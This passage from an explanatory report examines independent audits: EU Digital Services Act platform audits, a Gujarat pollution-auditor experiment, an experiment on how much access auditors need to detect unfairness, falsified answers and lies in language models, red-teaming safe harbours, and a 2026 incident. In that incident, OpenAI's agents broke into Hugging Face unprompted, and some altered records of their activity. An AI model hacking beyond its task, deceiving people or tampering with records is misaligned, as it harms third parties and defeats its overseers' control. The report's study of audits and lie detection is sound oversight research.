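- Its fee cannot depend on the result.

The platform itself checks that a firm meets these conditions before hiring it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed rules, also requires the platform to give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and test systems, and forbids it from influencing the auditor's methods.

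The auditor must reach its conclusions with *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence. This requires it to assess how it might be wrong. Suppose it is checking whether a platform deals promptly with reports of illegal posts. The platform gets millions of reports in 24 languages, so mistakes are likely (inherent risk). Its managers may not notice them (control risk). The auditor's sample may contain too few reports in Maltese to show that those wait for weeks (detection risk). The auditor can reduce only detection risk, so it has to test more when the other two risks are high.

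For each duty, the auditor gives one of three conclusions: *positive* if the platform complied, *positive with comments* if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements, and *negative* if it did not comply. An auditor that cannot reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

The auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. This does little harm when the duty is to publish a report by a deadline, but when the duty is to assess risks to elections, it gives the platform influence over how its own work is judged. The auditor can criticise a benchmark and must ask whether the platform identified its risks appropriately, but it has few outside standards for comparison. At least readers can sometimes see the benchmarks, which DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts among the useful disclosures in the first reports.

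The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the platform's compliance with its legal duties, which is negative if the conclusion on even one duty is negative. Suppose a service has 70 duties and a 94 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.94⁷⁰, or about 1.3 percent.

Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the platform must adopt an *audit implementation report* that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit report three months after the audit and can remove confidential information first.

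The Commission can order the platform to act, but the auditor cannot. The Commission treats the audit as only one source of evidence. It may demand information, open an investigation, accept binding commitments from the company or fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### How X answered a negative conclusion

X hired FTI Consulting for the first round of audits. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes what FTI found and how X responded.

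Article 34(2) lists features of a service that can affect systemic risks, including its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. The auditor has to check how the platform assessed each feature and whether it did so appropriately. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of all four. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not provide that assessment.

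FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to consider that the policy might also create risk, because the posts stay on the site. It gave X negative conclusions on Article 34(2) and on the duty to reduce risks.

X refused to carry out the recommendations. It said that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that what those duties required was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This argument has some force for the speech policy, since reasonable people could disagree about what a full assessment should include. But it does not explain why X failed to produce a document that it said existed.

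X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO's report, which X (2025) published, covers August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025 and reaches no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require periodic changes. But of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion while the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

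The firms' worry is understandable, but an auditor only has to judge the evidence available to it and can state what it did not see. If every auditor followed the group's advice, a platform under investigation could go years without an independent opinion on its most doubtful conduct. As of December 2025, the Commission had not said whether it accepted the practice.

### Three rounds of reports

Nineteen services published audit reports in late 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). But only X received a negative conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors withheld opinions on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and mostly approved of the rest.

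Albert found that auditors had mainly checked whether the paperwork on systemic risk was in order. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do these assessments, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

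In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive and Snapchat's was positive with comments. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, calculated that negative conclusions fell from 11 percent to 6 percent and positive ones rose from 72 percent to 79 percent. Some of this may be real improvement, but the percentages seem to leave out duties on which the auditor withheld judgment, because the three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 percent in both years. If so, a platform that went from a negative conclusion to none, as X did, would make the figures look better.

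Google (2025) objected to letting one failure determine the overall opinion. EY had found that Google's services met 331 of their audited obligations, or 94 percent, yet every service received a negative opinion. Google called this a "binary standard" and said that a negative conclusion might concern only how a service documents its compliance. EY's report on Google Play, also published by Google (2025), separates partial compliance from non-compliance and marks problems that Google has already fixed, so readers can learn much more from those details than from the overall opinion.

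*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the third-round reports available on December 1, 2026, when some had still not been published. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

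The Commission's decisions provide little evidence of how accurate the audits are, because auditors often gave no opinion on the conduct the Commission was investigating.

| Service | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Negative on systemic risk in 2024, then none in 2025 | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 over transparency, with its systemic-risk investigation still open |
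| AliExpress | None on systemic risk in 2024 | Later fined it €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | None on systemic risk in 2024 | Was investigating their handling of systemic risk at the time |
| Pornhub | Non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and 2026 | Officials called for age verification |

The Commission and national regulators also searched the first round of reports for the most common risks across the EU, as Scott (2025) explains in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) says the EU is now testing companies' risk assessments, particularly on children's safety and addictive design. Decisions in those cases could be compared with auditors' conclusions.

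### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test an alternative.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The scheme's safeguards look strict compared with the DSA's. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors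 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
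- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked a sample of these factories too. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit:

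| Share of soot and dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors chosen by the factories falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the factory was not their customer, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

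Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized factories. The regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 percent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

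Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

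### From chimneys to recommendation systems

Gujarat's auditors reported nearly everyone as compliant. The DSA's auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they gave negative overall opinions on 19 of 23 services, which would be unlikely if clients could simply buy good results. Large audit firms have reputations to protect, which may help keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but say recent American experience shows that it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

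Repeat checks would suit some of the DSA's duties. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that covered all such videos. An auditor could estimate how many unlabelled videos were AI-generated by checking a random sample, and a second team could then check the same sample. The platform would have to preserve the sample, because its content and software might change even in the couple of weeks that Gujarat's colleges took.

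A second review cannot settle whether X properly assessed the risks of its speech policy, because two honest auditors could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the checker might only teach auditors to guess the checker's opinion. Before such a bonus could work, the Commission would need to say what a good assessment contains. It has started to do this in its guidelines on children, and on that subject FTI was willing to reject a platform's reasoning outright.

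Random assignment would also be harder under the DSA than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Some of the few qualified firms may be ineligible because they advise the platform, and a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated service. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A regulator could assign a firm for three years, which would at least prevent a platform from replacing it after one bad report.

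A central fund looks easier to arrange, because the largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. The fund could cost more than the present system, because repeat checks would add to the auditors' work. EY already reached about 350 conclusions on Google's services in one year. The Commission could limit the expense by repeating only a random sample of tests, as Gujarat did.

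### Accreditation, an oversight board and outside researchers

Raji, who led the work on SMACTR, also helped write two proposals for making outside auditors more trustworthy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons from auditing in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. It proposes an audit oversight board to accredit and set standards for auditors, and a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide what to examine. Raji and her co-authors warn that without these institutions, audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable.

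*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is based on a survey of 152 people in the field and ten interviews. It recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, notice to people subject to algorithmic decisions, and disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them. It also recommends that auditors consider reports of real harm and involve the people most likely to be harmed. It suggests accreditation only as a possibility.

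The DSA meets some of these recommendations. Its audits are compulsory and the reports are public, although Albert says auditors describe their methods and evidence so vaguely that outsiders struggle to judge them. Affected people have a small role in the audits. The auditor must check whether and how the platform tested its assumptions with the groups most at risk, but does not have to speak to those groups itself.

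The DSA has no accreditation scheme or oversight board for auditors. In the United States, a board set up in 2002 decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Albert reports that a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. A similar body for the DSA could penalise careless work and rule on whether auditors may withhold opinions during investigations. But accreditation can also protect established firms. Entry requirements that favoured experience of large corporate audits could shut out university groups and small specialists who understand algorithms better.

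Article 40 of the DSA also lets some of those outsiders study a platform's internal data. A national regulator can approve researchers who want the data to study systemic risks. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator then requests the data from the platform, which can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A separate rule gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on the platform. X's €120 million fine was partly for failing to provide this access.

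The platform neither chooses nor pays these researchers, so they have no contract to lose. Auditors can use their published work as evidence, and might find it harder to approve a risk assessment that it contradicts. But researchers choose their own questions, so they may never examine whether a platform meets a dull but important duty. And while a platform must respond to an auditor's recommendations, it has no obligation to respond to researchers' findings.

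## An experiment on how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

Under the DSA, a platform must give its auditor access to its data, staff and test systems. Elsewhere, an outside auditor often has to negotiate for access. Auditors ask to look inside the model, and companies object that this could expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much an audit gains from deeper access, and whether more test queries or more computing power can make up for the lack of it.

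### The argument over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case for deeper access. They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how probable the model considered each word |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model's internals through the company's servers, without being able to copy the model |
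| White-box | See and copy everything inside the model, and retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, documents and internal test results |

A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so black-box tests can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out. The auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter blocked it. And a company that knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

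With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, instead of guessing. Retraining the model on a few examples can bring out harmful abilities that its developer had trained it not to display. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects a chatbot of pandering to users' political views. Black-box tests can only find examples of pandering or fail to find any. Finding that nothing in the model's internal values distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading those values are still imperfect.

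Casper and colleagues think companies can control the risk of leaks. Auditors could work through the company's servers or on its premises, and sign confidentiality agreements as financial auditors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. AI developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be a bigger risk than auditors.

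Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works on every kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. On this view, an auditor who wants more access should be able to explain why. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the EU on the draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

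Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, point out that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

### Seven steps and a contour map

In the experiment, a small neural network called a *probe* acts as the auditor. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources separately. *Access* is how far into the audited model the probe can see. *Data* is the number of queries, or recorded exchanges, with the model. *Computing power* is the size of the probe, measured in adjustable values, or parameters.

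The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe and train it on cases where the researchers already know the right answer.
4. Decide which resources to vary, and which amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
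7. Draw *level curves*, which join the combinations that give the same score.

A level curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If a curve runs from many queries and little access to few queries and deep access, an auditor can swap one resource for the other. Goyal and colleagues call such resources *fungible*. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

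They applied the procedure to three tasks, with 64 runs for each combination of resources.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
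| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

### Estimating a fairness gap

The *fairness gap* is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If A marks the group and f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, the gap is

Δ = | average of f(x) where A = 1 − average of f(x) where A = 0 |

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. The gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. (New York's impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides them, which gives 0.67.)

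An auditor who doesn't know these rates has to estimate them from test applications. With two men and two women, each group's approval rate can only come out as 0, 50 or 100 percent, so the estimated gap must be 0, 50 or 100 points. It cannot be close to the true 20. With *n* applications split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays, is √(0.96 ÷ *n*) in this example:

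| Test applications | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49 points |
| 10 | 31 points |
| 50 | 14 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point |

Halving the error takes four times as many applications.

Goyal and colleagues trained their 1,650 classifiers on invented data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. They measured each model's true gap on 10,000 data points. They then trained the probes on 1,155 of the models and tested them on 253 others.

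More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor with black-box access can already see and mainly needs more of.

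The finding about computing power is less convincing. With 100 queries, the probe in the main results took 5,450 numbers as input, because it was given a measure of distance between every pair of queries. The smallest probes had one neuron per layer to process these numbers. An auditor who simply counted approvals would need almost no computing power, so the result partly reflects the probe's design.

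### Detecting falsified answers

An audit can also fail because its evidence is false. Earlier research has shown that a company could tamper with what it gives an auditor to make an unfair system look fair. A model might also behave differently if it detects a test. In the second task, the probe had to pick out the genuine answers among those the developer reported to the auditor. Half were genuine, and half did not belong to the query the auditor had sent.

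The score was *AUROC*, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

With only the model's final yes-or-no prediction, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries or parameters they had. A plausible answer looks the same whether or not it is genuine. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the score then rose as follows:

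- by 0.08 when the probe could see the model's raw score behind the yes or no
- by 0.06 with the hidden layer nearest the output (a hidden layer is one of the model's intermediate stages of calculation)
- by almost nothing with the middle layer
- by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input, probably because it keeps traces of the query that later layers lose.

These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even with full access the probes put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. The average includes runs with a single query per model, which did little better than guessing, so an auditor with plenty of data would do better than the average. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

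Access matters here because a company can alter one answer more easily than it can invent a consistent set of internal values. A zero-knowledge proof, like those in the visa lottery proposal, could instead show that an answer came from the right model and input.

### Detecting lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models: Mistral Small, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Their data came from *Liars' Bench*, a published collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks a model whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." A separate instruction, which is withheld from the probe, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

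The table gives average AUROC over the four models, for the largest probe:

| What the probe can see | 100 exchanges | 3,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also how probable the model considered its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Nearly all the benefit of access to the hidden layers came from one layer. A probe given that layer and 100 exchanges scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe given 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

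How well extra data made up for having no access to hidden layers depended heavily on the model. For Gemma, 3,000 exchanges without hidden layers gave about the same result as 100 exchanges with one (0.932 and 0.930). For Mistral, the extra data helped more than the layer. For Qwen, the extra data helped much less than the layer (0.88 against 0.98).

These scores are for one kind of lie, and an auditor will rarely know in advance how a model might deceive people. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picks a different multiple-choice answer than it normally would, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

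More training data made this slightly worse when the probe could see hidden layers, and deeper access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the probes learned details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the hidden instruction to deceive. If so, a score of 0.99 partly measures how well a probe detects an instruction to lie. An auditor might gain more from training probes on a wider variety of lies than from access to another layer or another thousand exchanges of the same kind.

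### How far the results reach

The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could do with the same resources, because a better method might extract more from them. To keep the probes small, the researchers compressed each hidden layer of the language models to 256 numbers. In a comparison in the paper's appendix, a standard statistical method scored 0.994 using only the uncompressed layer nearest Mistral's output, while the best probe scored 0.989 using all six compressed layers. So when extra access brings no improvement, the probe may have been unable to use it.

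The classifiers in the first two tasks are tiny. Each takes five numbers as input and has 865 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. An outside auditor is unlikely to have a probe larger than a leading language model. The lie-detection task used models of realistic size but covered only one audit question and relied on benchmark data.

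The experiment also leaves out much of what Casper and colleagues asked for. The probes could read a model's internal values, but the experiment did not include retraining the model, searching for inputs that make it fail, or reading its developer's documents. It counted only the size of the probe as computing power, and not the machines an auditor would need to run thousands of long tests. The results therefore don't refute the case for white-box audits, but they do show that reading internal values helps much more with some questions than with others.

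Real auditors can't use the procedure directly, because it requires every level of access and knowing the right answers in advance. For a company's unreleased model, the company or a government laboratory would have to run the procedure. Computing power need not be an obstacle, since training all the lie-detection probes took about 458 hours of graphics-processor time.

### What auditors should be entitled to

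Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. New York's auditors of hiring tools would probably gain more from complete records of applicants than from seeing inside the software. For an audit of deception, a company might let the auditor read one layer near the output, which would reveal much less than access to the whole model. But a rule based on Gemma would be wrong for Mistral, because with 3,000 exchanges and a small probe, full access added 0.08 to the score on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral.

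Auditors and companies could also bargain over the mix. A company that won't reveal its model's internals could offer more queries instead, which would be a good trade for a fairness audit if the answers are genuine. If the company might falsify them, the auditor would need deeper access or another way to verify them, because in the experiment an auditor who saw only the final predictions could not detect false answers, however many queries it made. Outsiders sometimes don't get even black-box access. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of a 2026 security incident at OpenAI could not query the main model involved.

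The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would give some auditors legal powers. A new official in the Department of Commerce would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, very large developers would have to use one of these organizations at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted materials. Unredacted documents are a form of outside-the-box access.

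### Protecting testers who have no contract

Many outside testers have no agreement with the company and use ordinary accounts, which give them only black-box access. The experiment suggests that this access may be nearly enough to estimate a fairness gap if testers can send many queries. A company would also find it hard to falsify their results if it doesn't know which accounts are theirs, but it can close an account once it notices the testing.

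*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that this had happened to researchers testing systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge each case. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work, and the company repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests without warning or explanation. The leading companies' terms of service banned much of this research, including attempts to get around a model's safety measures. According to the paper, this discourages people from testing for the most serious flaws or publishing what they find.

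They ask companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, a company might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake.

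In return, testers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at their data. These promises could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only a government can rule out.

Longpre and colleagues argue that anyone who misused the system would lose the legal protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher, because it depends on what they did, which a court can examine afterwards. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone. They suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. They also object to policies, such as Meta's and Anthropic's at the time, under which the company alone decided whether a tester had acted in good faith.

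OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that there was still no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company may not decide by itself that a tester acted in bad faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. But adoption is voluntary, and each company still chooses which of its systems testers may examine.

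The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as a search for a security flaw.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state measures on advanced AI, four of them already law, and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI models in authorised tests. Disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, worries that the duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse these researchers' requests. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. Developers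 there don't have to plan for authorised tests as a cyberattack risk, but the law doesn't stop them from treating such tests as misuse.

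## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an outside investigation on the company's terms

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI models could hack, agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program that carries out a long task with little human direction.) Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. The attack peaked from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

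OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. It also published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its side. But Goyal and colleagues describe the three outsiders' work as the only external investigation.

### What OpenAI allowed

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms of the investigation along with its findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits. It estimates that it used about $400,000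 worth.

OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13 as the period to investigate, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The investigators could not check OpenAI's reason for starting on June 26. The end date has better support, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off the agents on July 13.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. METR had already proposed questions like the first six for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which served its interests because other people had written the test. The question was still worth asking, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with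 one another were among those 198.

Everything else was out of scope, including:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general terms of their work. It could redact any other information that was not already public.

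### Working with the company's records

OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. After the investigators pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

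The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity from July 7 to 13. This check would probably have revealed a gap if OpenAI had withheld inconvenient transcripts, unless the company had also removed the matching messages. The agents had altered small parts of some records, and the investigators could not rule out changes they had missed.

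About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it too. That is a defensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company. But it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under different conditions to find out what would have stopped it, or whether it would have done something worse.

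The investigators also had more transcripts than they could read. Many were millions of tokens long. If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. To help, OpenAI raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

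These AI assistants made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another did not say explicitly that an attacking agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case of an assistant lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught one. They thought a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. A longer investigation could have included more manual checks, and perhaps a second analysis with another company's model.

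### Redactions and the next invitation

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the public report, the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

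OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, they write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

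Few auditors admit to this kind of pressure, and the admission helps readers judge the report, though they cannot tell which passages the pressure softened. The admission also suggests that turning down a fee does not make an investigator fully independent. METR still depends on AI companies for future invitations, much as the audit firms in Gujarat depended on factories for future contracts.

### The case for an accident investigator

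In a letter to OpenAI on September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. The official period was 18 days, but hardly any of the records came from the first 11, so the complaint about the data is close to the truth.

The dates mattered because the trouble started earlier. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed unauthorised activity by an agent in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security problem in early July did not realise its significance. It concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its safeguards, so the public has only the company's word on both. Nathan Calvin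 of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the outside report was good but hardly dealt with OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

METR had wanted more access than it got. In late July, it proposed that investigators of serious incidents should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested retraining models without parts of their data to find out what caused the behaviour.

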